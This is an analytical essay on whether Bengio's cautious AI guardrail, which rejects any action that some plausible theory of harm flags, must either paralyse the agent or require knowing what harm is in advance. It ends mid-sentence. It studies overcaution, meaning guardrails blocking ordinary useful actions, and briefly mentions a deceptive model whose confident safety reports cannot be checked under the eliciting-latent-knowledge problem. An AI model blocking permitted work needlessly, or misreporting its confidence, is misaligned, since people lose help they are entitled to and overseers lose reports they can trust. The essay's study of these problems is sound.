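# The paralysis objection: can an agent be required to avoid harm under every plausible theory of harm?

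## What is the conservative rule, and what does it promise?

Suppose an agent (a person, a committee or a machine) wants to avoid causing harm but does not know which account of harm is correct. One cautious policy is to refuse any action that is harmful on at least one account the agent still takes seriously. The paralysis objection is that an agent with this policy will refuse nearly everything useful, unless it already knows almost exactly what harm is.

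The questions behind this policy belong to ethics and decision theory and are much older than the present debate, but its best-known recent form comes from AI safety. In February 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed it in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* as a way to stop a highly capable AI system from taking catastrophic actions. His version is convenient to work with because it includes an explicit argument for why the policy is safe.

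### Theories of harm

A theory of harm is a hypothesis that gives, for each action, a probability that the action causes harm. That probability depends on an estimate of what the action will bring about and a view on whether that outcome counts as harm, and theories can differ on either. For example, two engineers may disagree about a fact, such as whether a dam will flood the lower fields. Or they may agree on which fields will flood and that the owners will be paid a fair price, but disagree about whether flooding a field against its owner's wishes harms the owner.

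Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a formula that shows both ingredients, for the simple case of an agent that can observe the full state of its world. Leaving out a reward term that plays no part here, it is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid s, a, \tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s, a)\, P_{\text{harm}}(s')$$

where $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $\tau$ the theory and $s'$ a state that might come next. The factor $P_\tau$ is the factual part, and $P_{\text{harm}}$ is the probability that a given state is a harmful one. In this simple case $P_{\text{harm}}$ stays the same from theory to theory, but nothing in their framework requires that: the probability of harm can be any function of the theory, and they put ambiguity about the meaning of "harm" into the same distribution as ambiguity about the world. So a theory in this sense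 is a package, with some physics and psychology in it and also a reading of a contested word.

Before looking at any evidence the agent gives each theory a probability, its prior. Bengio suggests a prior that favours simple theories: if a theory takes $L$ bits to write down in some language, its prior is proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that every extra bit halves it. Then the data $D$ arrive and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior,

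$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\, P(D \mid \tau),$$

which is just the prior multiplied by how well the theory accounts for the data. Theories that fit badly sink towards zero. Bengio expects only a tiny fraction to stay compatible with the evidence, and those survivors make up the plausible set. (How high a posterior must be for a theory to count as plausible is a choice, and his post does not make it.)

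An agent that keeps only its best theory, rather than a set of plausible ones, can be confidently wrong. Bengio makes this complaint about standard machine learning, where training tends to settle on a single hypothesis that fits the data and to ignore rivals that fit equally well. More data does not always eliminate the rivals, since several causal models can be compatible with even an infinite supply of passive observations. In a December talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) gave the example of a robot in front of two doors. On one theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. On the other, the cake is on the left and nothing much happens on the right. If the theories are equally likely, a robot that picks one at random and goes for the cake has a one in four chance of killing people, because half the time it picks the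 cake-on-the-left theory, and half of those times that theory is false. A robot that keeps both theories in mind goes right, since neither theory predicts deaths there.

### The rule and the argument for it

Bengio's rule generalises what the sensible robot does. An agent under this rule rejects an action if any theory in the plausible set gives it a probability of harm above a fixed threshold. The agent also needs a default action for when it has rejected everything else, and this is usually to do nothing. Bengio and his co-authors think of the rule as a guardrail, a check that accepts or rejects actions proposed by an agent. In the simulations in their 2024 paper, the episode ends when the guardrail has rejected every action, so the agent does nothing more.

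The argument that this is safe has very few moving parts:

1. The true theory, the one whose verdicts on harm are in fact correct, is somewhere in the plausible set.
2. If an action really does carry a risk of harm above the threshold, then the true theory gives it a probability above the threshold.
3. So at least one theory in the plausible set does.
4. Therefore, if no theory in the set gives the action a probability above the threshold, the action's real risk is not above the threshold either.

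This argument is valid, and it is attractive because the agent never has to find out which theory is true, as long as it is sure that the true one is still in the set.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 1. Bengio supports it by letting hypotheses be computer programs of any length, so that the space contains a correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could come up with. He then claims that the correct hypothesis must be among the plausible ones by definition, because it is the best possible account of the data. That seems a little hasty, because a false theory can fit finite data better than the true one by luck, and so the later paper replaces the certainty with a probability that the true theory stays in the set. Step 1 also requires the true theory to start with a prior above zero (statisticians call this realizability) and the data to be genuine and not consistently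 wrong.

Step 4 is also hard to carry out, because there are infinitely many hypotheses and no agent can check each one. Bengio wants to train neural networks to search for a plausible theory on which the action is catastrophic or, better, to prove mathematically that no such theory exists. Without a proof, finding no such theory is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough.

The rule also promises less than the word "safe" suggests, because its threshold applies to one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues calculate that in their own simulations, which run for at most 25 steps, a 0.1 probability of harm from each action would give about a 0.93 chance of at least one harm over 25 steps. The most recent version of the proposal, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), therefore has a second threshold for the whole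 run of decisions. It separately assumes that a system which passes the check on each action will also stay below this overall limit.

The original post's formula does not match its verbal statement of the rule. In words, as stated above, any plausible theory that predicts major harm is enough for a rejection. The formula instead tests whether $P(\tau, \text{harm} \mid a, c, D)$ exceeds the threshold, where $c$ is the context. This is a joint probability, in effect the theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory. If a theory has a posterior of 0.04 and disaster is certain under it, the joint probability is 0.04, which does not trigger a rejection at a threshold of 0.05. If that theory is true, the four-step argument no longer gives any protection. The argument supports Bengio's verbal version, so "the conservative rule" should refer to that one.

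### Why a majority is not enough

The obvious alternative is to combine the theories by voting or averaging. Bengio started with averaging, and the simple scheme in his 2023 talk rejects an action if its average probability of harm across all theories, weighted by their posteriors, is above a threshold. Towards the end of the talk, he noted that the correct theory might be the only one that predicts danger, in which case the average could be very small.

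Bengio and colleagues illustrate this worry with a committee of wise people whose theories about the world all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A vote works if the majority happens to agree with that member, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose nine of ten members see no risk in a proposal, while the tenth puts the probability of harm at 0.4 (the numbers are only for illustration). The proposal wins the vote nine to one. It also passes under a threshold of 0.05, because the average of their probability estimates is 0.04. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the committee has accepted a 40 per cent chance of harm.

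Now let the committee go by its most cautious member. Whoever has the correct theory is in the room, so the highest figure in the room cannot be lower than the correct one. In symbols, with $S$ for the plausible set and $\tau^*$ for the true theory,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S} P(\text{harm} \mid a, \tau).$$

This works without knowing who is right. But if the tenth member is a crank, the committee turns down a harmless proposal in the same way. Real committee members are not equally wise, and the paper uses posteriors to correct for that, but a posterior only helps against cranks whose theories fit the data badly. The inequality puts an upper bound on the true risk but doesn't show how far below that bound it lies. The paper lists overcautiousness first among its open problems, noting that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still class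 harmless actions as harmful. Bengio's accompanying post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, listed "moderate overcautiousness" as something still to be achieved.

### Where the theories come from

Bengio rejects having the agent learn the concept of harm from many examples labelled by human judges, because it could too easily overfit them, that is, learn some pattern that matches the labelled cases and goes wrong on new ones. In the later post he adds that labelling enough situations by hand seems impractical. He proposes instead to state the kind of harm that matters in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or with a document like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to have the AI system consider every reading of those words that is plausible given all the human culture in its data. Vague wording then adds theories to the set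 instead of forcing the system to guess one meaning.

The 2026 paper keeps this arrangement. Designers specify a harmful event in natural language, and the posterior covers several interpretations of it. Bengio and colleagues say that they do not settle whether the designers have picked the right event, and that picking one robust enough to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They add that the choice need not be perfect for their purposes, and that their system is not guaranteed to converge on the moral truth. Their guardrail also measures risk differently, by comparing the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. They therefore assume that withholding is the conservative option, and note that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

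The system can only approximate the posterior, so Bengio also considers how the approximation could go wrong. He worries least about slightly inaccurate probabilities, because more training can correct them and error estimates can allow for them in the meantime. He is also not very worried about spurious theories, which the system treats as plausible although the data do not support them. A spurious theory can make the agent reject an action it should have allowed, but the true theory is still in the set, so the guarantee still holds. Spurious theories are also fairly easy to catch, because the system can generate hypotheses from its own network and test them against the data.

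Bengio calls a missing theory the really serious danger. If the true theory has dropped out, step 1 of the argument is false and the agent may be confidently wrong about a catastrophe. The same test does not find the missing theory, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it. Bengio proposes generating hypotheses more adventurously than the trained network would, and making sure that the system at least considers every theory humans have written down, discarding those that contradict the data. In the 2023 talk he said that this gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which is that no human would find the chosen action outrageously dangerous, though it might still be dangerous in a way that no human foresaw.

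So the design strongly favours including theories. Including any one theory loses little, at worst some useful actions, while leaving one out could be catastrophic. The paralysis objection concerns how these small losses add up as more theories are included.

### A village with unsafe water

For example, a village has unsafe drinking water, and an agent can treat the water, repair the pipes, dam the river to make a new reservoir, or wait. The agent's plausible set contains three theories. T1 counts injury as harm and has a posterior of 0.6. T2 counts overriding what people would agree to, with a posterior of 0.3. T3 counts any lasting change to the surroundings, with a posterior of 0.1. The threshold is 0.05. These numbers and the probabilities of harm in the table are fictional.

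| Action | T1: injury (0.6) | T2: overriding agreement (0.3) | T3: lasting change (0.1) | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the water | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | reject |
| Repair the pipes | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | reject |
| Dam the river | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | reject |
| Wait | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | reject |

The dam fails on every theory, which seems right. Treatment is very unlikely to injure anyone, but it fails on T2, because some villagers may not want chemicals in their water, and on T3. Waiting is perfectly fine under T3 and just within the threshold under T2, but it fails on T1, where the probability of harm is 0.40 because people who go on drinking bad water get ill. So no option passes, not even waiting, which the agent would normally fall back on. This is the strict form of paralysis. In a milder form, the default passes but every useful action fails.

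The robot at the two doors avoided this problem because one door was acceptable on both theories. Without T3, the village would also have an acceptable option, since repairing the pipes would pass with harm probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03. The other three options would still fail. Whether the village gets its pipes fixed therefore depends on a theory with a posterior of one in ten. (With the joint probability in Bengio's formula, repair would pass even with T3 in the set, since its largest product is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the other three would still fail.) If T3 is true, the rule has prevented a one in four chance of real harm, but if T3 is spurious, people stay ill and the rule has prevented no harm.

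The agent cannot use the table to tell these cases apart, and it is not obvious what else it should examine. T1 and T3 may agree about where the trench will run and how long the scar will last, and differ only on whether the scar is a harm. Bengio expects the data to rule out conspiracy theories and incoherent theories, but T3 is neither, and a survey of the riverbank will not refute it.

If the agent keeps its plausible set broad enough to be sure of including the true theory, then for almost any useful action, the set will probably also include a theory like T3 under which that action is too risky. The agent could narrow the set until useful actions pass, but it would already have to know which theories of harm to reject, which is most of the knowledge the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

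## Why would the rule either block every useful action or require the answer in advance?

The village lost its last option because of a theory with a posterior of one in ten. Turning that example into a general objection takes a few more assumptions. Say that a theory blocks an action if it gives the action a probability of harm above the threshold. Then the argument runs as follows:

1. The conservative rule allows an action only if no theory in the plausible set blocks it.
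2. So adding a theory to the set can take options away but can never give one back.
3. The argument that the rule is safe works only if the true theory is in the set.
4. An agent that does not already know almost exactly what harm is can be sure of including the true theory only by keeping a broad set.
5. For almost any useful action, a broad set contains some theory that blocks it.
6. Therefore an agent without that knowledge must either lose almost every useful action or stop being sure that the rule is safe.

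The claims about what the rule allows are true by definition or follow by simple logic, and the need for the true theory follows from the argument for safety. But the two claims about broad sets (4 and 5) are guesses about which theories exist and how their verdicts are spread over actions, and nobody can derive them from the rule alone.

### Options only disappear

Write $A(\tau)$ for the actions that a theory $\tau$ does not block. The rule allows the actions that all these lists have in common,

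$$A(S) = \bigcap_{\tau \in S} A(\tau),$$

so enlarging the set $S$ can shorten the list but never lengthen it. In the village, T1 (injury) alone leaves treatment and pipe repair, T2 (overriding agreement) takes away treatment, and T3 (lasting change) takes away the pipes. The order makes no difference, and no later theory can bring the pipes back, however sensible it is.

If the agent admits every possible theory of harm, the rule blocks every action, including waiting. For each action, some theory forbids exactly that action, and one very short theory, "everything is harmful", forbids them all. Nobody proposes admitting every theory. Bengio keeps only theories that fit the data and prefers simple ones, so the objection holds only if the theories that remain under both criteria still block too much.

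Many troublesome theories are too improbable to pass. We can take any theory that fits the data and add an exception saying that repairing this particular pipe in this particular village is harmful. If nothing in the data bears on the exception, the two theories explain the data equally well and differ only in length. Under Bengio's prior, an exception that takes $k$ extra bits to write down gives the new theory a posterior $2^{-k}$ times that of the original. Singling out one pipe might take 50 bits, which would make the new theory about a quadrillion times less probable than the original and hardly plausible. Short, general exceptions lower the probability much less, by a factor of about a thousand at ten bits and only 32 at five. The objection therefore needs a few short theories that each block many actions, not an endless supply of silly ones.

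### How fast would the options run out?

A simple calculation makes the objection look strong. Suppose an action is safe, and each theory wrongly blocks it with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The probability that none of $n$ theories blocks it is $0.95^n$, which is about 0.60 for ten theories, 0.08 for 50 and 0.006 for 100. With 100 theories, the rule would therefore block nearly all safe actions, even though each theory alone permits 95 per cent of them.

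The weak point is the assumption that the theories err independently. People build theories of harm from the same cases and concepts, so the theories will often share errors. The table below uses invented numbers. Every row has 100 theories with an average error rate of 5 per cent, and only the overlap between their errors varies.

| How the wrong verdicts overlap | Safe actions left after 100 theories |
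|---|---|
| All theories make the same mistakes | 95% |
| Five groups of 20 theories, with the same mistakes inside a group and independent mistakes between groups | 77% |
| Each theory blocks 80% of safe actions with probability 0.001 and the other 20% with probability 0.246, independently | 72% |
| Each theory blocks every safe action with probability 0.05, independently | 0.6% |
| The mistakes overlap as little as possible | 0%, after only 20 theories |

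So knowing the error rate of the individual theories barely helps to predict how many safe actions all of them will permit. The 72 per cent case is probably the closest to ordinary life, where most actions are uncontroversial and a minority are contentious. (If errors are independent for any given action but some actions are more contentious than others, the average survival rate is at least as high as in the uniform calculation, because $(1-p)^n$ is convex in $p$.) The worst case is also conceivable. A cook who follows the food rules of every religion and diet at once loses most of the menu, even if each rule forbids little, because the rules forbid different things.

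The calculation also considers only one action, while the agent can choose among many and needs only one useful action to pass. With a thousand safe and useful actions to choose from, and independent errors throughout, about six would pass all 100 theories on average, and the chance that none passes is about 0.3 per cent. But a few more theories can offset a much larger number of options. Because each extra theory removes a fixed fraction of the remaining options, about 135 theories cut a thousand options down to one, and only about 270 do the same to a million.

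An agent can also design actions to satisfy the rule. If pipe repair fails on T3 because of the trench, the agent can propose relining the pipes from the inside. This works when a theory blocks an action because of a detail the agent can change, but not when it blocks the whole class of actions that somebody wanted the agent to perform.

### Harm as whatever humans would not understand

AI safety researchers discussing Bengio's post online in 2024 came up with a theory of this second sort, that harm occurs whenever a human would not understand what is going on. One critic guessed that an agent that pauses whenever any improbable theory predicts harm would be paralysed, because this theory is not improbable enough to ignore.

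It is short and hard to refute, at least when combined with ordinary judgement about the cases people understand. It then gives the ordinary answer in those cases, and there are no trustworthy human labels to contradict it in the rest. History offers a little evidence against it. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good account of how they work, and their patients were mostly better off. But the doctors could see the patients wake up, so this kind of evidence doesn't count against a version that applies only to outcomes people cannot check, even afterwards.

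This theory does not block everything, however. People understand pipe repair perfectly well, so an agent with this theory in its set could still fix the village's pipes if no other theory blocked the repair. What it loses is the work that goes beyond human understanding, which is the main reason for wanting a system more capable than people. Here the errors line up with usefulness, so a long menu of actions is no protection. (How much is lost also depends on what counts as understanding. If it means foreseeing every consequence, nobody understands pipe repair either.)

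The theory came up in a dispute about eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The standard example is a diamond in a vault with a camera pointed at it. A model may predict that a thief will take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. To find out whether the diamond is safe, people train a second model, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the first one predicts. They train it on cases where they know the right answer. A reporter that translates what the first model predicts about the diamond fits those cases no better than one that works out what a person watching the camera feed would believe. The two reporters disagree only when the feed is misleading, which is when people need the reporter to be right.

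The conservative rule needs a probability of harm from each theory. If a theory is a large neural network that predicts observations, nobody can simply read that probability off it. Bengio wants to train the system towards hypotheses that convert into natural language and back with as little error as possible. Where a whole theory will not convert, he wants at least its concepts to be interpretable. One critic replied that nearly all of the interesting work is in making theories interpretable, and worried that researchers would spend their effort on reliable probabilistic inference, which would not achieve much by itself.

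A more sympathetic participant suggested being cautious about the reporters too. The system would keep a range of reporters that included both the translator and the one that predicts human belief, and it would count a plan as bad if any of them reported a bad outcome. Nobody would then have to identify the right reporter, as long as it was somewhere in the range.

Another participant replied that this strategy was not new. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had already tried inferring a distribution over what people might want and then acting conservatively with respect to it. The participant then came closest to the paralysis objection, claiming that an agent admitting all possible harm predicates (rules that sort outcomes into harmful and harmless) is safe but completely useless. They added that it is quite hard to specify a distribution that covers the true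 harms and still lets the agent act, and apparently not much easier than learning a single predicate. An agent that does nothing may not even be safe, since inaction can also cause harm.

That comment contains both halves of the dilemma in a milder form. The commenter called the task hard but did not claim that the agent must already know almost exactly what harm is. The commenter also gave no example of a theory that would survive the evidence and still block too much, and the theory about human understanding comes from elsewhere in the discussion. No participant set out the premises in order or defended the strong conclusion, so readers have to assemble the full dilemma from several comments.

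Another comment questioned whether covering the reporters avoids ELK at all. Suppose a model predicts with high confidence that an action is safe, for reasons people cannot follow. The prediction may be right, or the reported confidence may be groundless, and the commenter could not see what information in training would distinguish the two cases. Without a solution to ELK, the remaining choices were to ignore the possibility of a deceptive model or to abstain from predictions in areas that humans do not understand. But abstaining there amounts to adopting the theory about human understanding as a policy, which gives up exactly the actions in dispute.

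### How much must the agent know to trim the set?

On at least one reading, there is a short proof that a good set of theories is about as hard to specify as one good theory. For any set $S$, let $H_S(a)$ be the highest probability of harm that any theory in $S$ gives to the action $a$. $H_S$ gives each action a single figure for harm, as one theory would, and an agent that used only $H_S$ would allow exactly the same actions as an agent that applied the conservative rule to all of $S$. So anyone who has specified a set that makes the agent both safe and useful has also specified a single standard of harm that does the same. Conversely, anyone who has specified a single theory that does this has also specified such a set, because the set can contain just that theory.

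But this single standard can be false, as long as it blocks every action whose real risk is above the threshold and allows at least one useful action. Suppose T2 is the true theory in the village, so that pipe repair and waiting are acceptable but treatment and the dam are not. A theory that blocks everything except pipe repair meets both conditions. It is wrong about waiting, and it could be wrong about almost every exact probability, but its only mistakes about what to block are on the cautious side, and it still allows the repair the village needs. The agent therefore needs only an upper bound on harm that is reasonably tight for some useful actions and loose for most others, rather than a theory of "almost exactly what harm is."

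For the same reason, premise 3 is stricter than safety requires. The safety argument uses the true theory to ensure that at least one theory in the set flags each dangerous action, but a false theory that is at least as cautious would flag those actions too. However, the agent has no general guarantee that the set contains such a theory.

The equivalence also leaves open how hard it is to write the set down. People can list several partial accounts of harm, each of which covers something the others miss, even if nobody can state the combined standard in advance. This supports the view that covering the right theory is easier than identifying it. In a toy case with 100 equally likely theories, naming the true one takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits of information, while naming a group of ten that contains it takes half as much, $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. With the independent errors assumed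 earlier, a given safe action would pass all ten with probability 0.60. The toy case makes the reply look stronger than it is, since nobody has a finite list of equally likely theories of harm, but it shows that someone can know a lot about which theory is right without being able to identify it.

Trimming by posterior is less flexible. The agent drops every theory whose posterior is below some cutoff, so it can't keep the true theory without also keeping every more probable one. If those more probable rivals together block every useful action, no cutoff keeps the true theory and still permits a useful action.

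In the 2024 discussion, one participant said a big advantage of the Bayesian approach was that an agent could choose how probable a theory must be before it counts, and vary this threshold with the context. The threshold does help against theories that are less probable than the true one. But the theory about human understanding may well be more probable than the true one, because it relies on a concept that is common in human writing, while the correct account of harm could be long and full of qualifications. A sceptic in the discussion made the related point that theories like this one ensure some probability of harm whenever the agent has to go beyond what people can label.

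The agent also doesn't know where the true theory ranks, so it needs a margin. The probabilistic bound that Bengio and colleagues prove for observations that need not be independent gives an idea of how large the margin has to be. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits how far certain random processes can ever rise above their starting value. Applied to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, it implies that

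$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\, P(\tau^*) \quad \text{for all } t$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$. An agent that keeps every theory above this level will, with that probability, never lose the true one.

For example, suppose the true theory takes 20 bits to write down, so its prior is about one in a million. To be 95 per cent sure of never dropping it, the agent sets $\delta = 0.05$ and keeps every theory with a posterior of at least about 1 in 21 million. Posteriors add up to one, so the agent can keep at most about 21 million theories at any moment. Good evidence might leave far fewer, but it doesn't change the cutoff. Each extra bit in the true theory's length halves the cutoff, and a realistic theory of harm would be much longer than 20 bits.

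So even with the theorem, the agent needs to know in advance a lower limit on the true theory's prior. With a prior based on length, that means an upper limit on how complicated the correct account of harm could be. This is much less than knowing the account itself, but a generous limit means a low cutoff, which can let in more theories that block useful actions. Premise 4 looks fairly strong here, because an agent that doesn't know the true theory's length has to consider a broader set of theories.

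*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft on an online forum, makes a more pessimistic argument about the same theorem. The theorem assumes realizability. Verifying this for a system that works in open-ended domains would require checking that its class of theories includes one that models the world in enough detail to get harm right. According to the draft, that check is just the safety problem the bound was supposed to address in another form, and if the assumption fails, the bound guarantees nothing.

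Designers face the circularity if they start with a narrow class of theories and have to show that it is good enough. This is less of a problem for Bengio's original approach, in which any computer program can be a hypothesis. If some program expresses the true theory, the class includes it, and nobody has to inspect the theories one at a time to know that. But a class that broad also includes all the overcautious programs, so the designers avoid the circularity by accepting a rule that blocks every useful action.

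*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* notes that the theorem treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, and that how to define such an event from ordinary language is still an open problem. If several readings of "harm" are equally good and none is correct, even a broad set of theories cannot include the true one, because no single theory is true.

How much an agent's designers must know in advance depends on what the agent is for. A water company can know a great deal about the risks of trenches, pressure and chemicals without a settled view on whether inheritance or eating meat is harmful. An agent that only repairs pipes could keep theories of harm that disagree wildly about those subjects, as long as none of them blocks ordinary repairs. Its designers need fairly modest knowledge, because they have to check only a short list of actions and can leave the rest of the concept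 of harm unsettled.

A general-purpose agent has no such list. It will meet tasks that its designers did not think of, including some that nobody has done before, and for each one it needs a set that blocks the dangerous options but leaves some useful option open. The more varied the tasks, the closer the required knowledge comes to a general account of harm. For familiar tasks, premise 5 depends on how often the accounts of harm that philosophers and lawyers take seriously disagree about ordinary actions, which people can examine.

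## How far do serious accounts of harm disagree about ordinary actions?

The main philosophical accounts of harm are a good test of premise 5 because nobody designed them to stop a cautious agent from acting. If they often disagree about everyday actions, the objection doesn't need theories that few people hold, but it does if they disagree mainly about strange cases.

A notion can be unclear in borderline cases and still give clear answers about ordinary actions such as mending a pipe. This matters because some philosophers are pessimistic about the notion of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley's view that it is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved notions.

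### Three accounts of harming a person

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. More precisely, Hanna (2015) says in *Harm* that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The closest possible world is roughly the one that differs least from ours. Adam Wingårdh calls accounts of this family dominant in the abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). They are attractive because they give the right answer for most thefts, injuries and lies.

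This account goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same result without the first. In an example of Bradley's, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm.

On the causal account, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for them. In the version used here, a state is a harm if the person would be better off without it. The heart attack caused Batman's death, and he would be better off alive, so it harmed him, whatever the cannonball would have done. But by the same reasoning, an agent can harm someone while preventing something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The driver, Bob, gets a mild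 injury instead of a severe one. The swerve caused the mild injury, and Bob would be better off without it, so on this account the self-driving car harmed him, though many people would say it helped him.

On the non-comparative account, to harm someone is to put them in a bad state, regardless of how well off they would otherwise have been. Elizabeth Harman lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death as such states. This account works well when somebody merely withholds a benefit. Suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. The comparative account implies that Batman has harmed Robin, because Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, which sounds absurd. The non-comparative account avoids this because lacking golf clubs is not a bad state. Its weakness is that people can lose a great deal without ending up badly off. In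 *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) give the example of a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot. The victim is still rich, but the theft surely harmed them.

The last standard test case involves a person who would not otherwise have existed. A couple conceive a child who will have a painful illness but a life that is still worth living. If they had waited a month, they would have had a different, healthy child. Conceiving the first child did not make her worse off, because she would not have existed if they had waited. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. On the comparative account her parents did not harm her, while on the non-comparative account they did.

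| Case | Comparative | Causal | Non-comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stranger's arm for fun | harm | harm | harm |
| Mending a neighbour's pipe without hurting anyone | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Heart attack just before the cannonball | no harm | harm | harm |
| Swerving into the fence to avoid a worse crash | no harm | harm | harm |
| Keeping the golf clubs | harm | harm, if a failure to act can be a cause | no harm |
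| Stealing half of a jackpot | harm | harm | no harm |
| Conceiving the child with the illness | no harm | depends on whether she could have existed without it | harm |

The accounts disagree in five of the table's seven rows, but philosophers devised most of these cases to produce disagreement, so the table is little evidence of how often the accounts disagree in practice. Wingårdh also thinks that objections from special cases have limited force. When an account gives an absurd answer, its defenders usually revise it. For example, Thieme's *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* changes the comparative account so that only the relevant alternatives to an act count. Since everyone tests their account against much the same judgements about familiar cases, the versions that survive should agree about those cases fairly well.

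Two of the splits also arise with common actions, however. If a company hires Ann when it would otherwise have hired Bob, Bob is worse off than he would have been. On the plain comparative account, the company has harmed him, just as Batman harmed Robin. A dentist who fills a tooth causes pain, which is on Harman's list. Neither account is contrived, and an agent with both in its plausible set could neither hire anyone nor fill a tooth.

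Philosophers can accept these verdicts because they usually treat harm as one reason against an action, which consent or a larger benefit can outweigh. Under the conservative rule, any harm rules the action out. The natural fix is to count only serious harm, as Bengio does with his term "major harm". This mostly excludes Bob's disappointment and the sore tooth, and leaves death, maiming, ruin and the like. The accounts rarely disagree about whether an everyday action has directly caused one of those.

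### What two formal definitions do to a medical choice

Medicine is a harder test because it is an ordinary activity in which serious harm is always possible. Researchers have also measured the disagreement in medicine.

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula. They compare what happens to a person under an action $a$ with what would have happened to the same person under a default action $\bar a$. In simplified notation, the expected harm is

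$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\}\big],$$

where $U$ measures how well the person fares. The maximum is inside the average, so a gain for one patient cannot cancel a loss for another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80 per cent, yet Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first. Their formula explains why. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it. (It makes up for this by saving 40 per cent of patients from the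 disease, against 30 per cent for Treatment 1.)

Beckers and colleagues start from the causal account and add a default utility $d$, which is a level of well-being that serves as the baseline. An event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a technical notion of cause that gives the right result in the heart attack case. Under the first, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because nobody expects Robin to get any and so he does not fall below the default. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, every season, the default would be higher and keeping them would be a harm. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't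 expect one.

In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the size of the harm is

$$\max\{0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\},$$

where $u(o)$ is the utility of the actual outcome and $u(o')$ that of the outcome under the alternative. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest figure counts. Beckers and colleagues apply this to the same two treatments, with being cured as the default. Treatment 2 now harms all 20 per cent of patients who die after it, because it really does kill them, even if the disease would have killed some of them later. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent. Of the 20 per cent who die after it, four in five would have survived on Treatment 2, so giving them Treatment 1 instead caused their deaths.

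| Option | Patients who die | Harm with no treatment as the default (Richens and colleagues) | Harm with a cure as the default (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Neither team gives the 46 per cent figure, but it follows from the same assumptions. Half of the patients die untreated, and 92 per cent of those would have been saved by at least one of the treatments.

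With a threshold of 0.05, the first definition blocks only Treatment 2, while the second blocks all three options, including doing nothing. So a serious, published account of harm can produce strict paralysis in a standard textbook choice. The paralysis comes from the second definition alone, not from its conflict with the first, because its demanding baseline holds the doctor to the best result that any available option would have given each patient.

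Richens and colleagues object to this baseline because a doctor usually can't know which drug would have worked for a particular patient, and because people normally call a weaker drug less beneficial rather than harmful. This seems right when the question is whether to approve a drug. Beckers and colleagues make an equally good objection to the other baseline. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that a different default should be used when asking about a doctor who neglects a duty to treat.

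Both teams leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition, and both regard this as a strength. This is awkward for a cautious agent, because each reasonable default is in effect another theory of harm. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a patient can stay on a drug that keeps them stable or have an operation that would cure them but carries a small risk of death. Minimising expected harm favours the operation if the default is full health, but the drug if the default is the patient's present condition. If an agent rejects every action that is harmful under any reasonable default, the most demanding default will account for nearly all the rejections, much as one strict theory ruled out the last option in the village example.

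### The Paralysis Argument

So far the harms have been close to the actions that caused them. An argument by the philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen removes that limit, and it uses only moral principles that many people accept. It appeared in a journal in 2021, and the working paper, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, sets it out roughly as follows:

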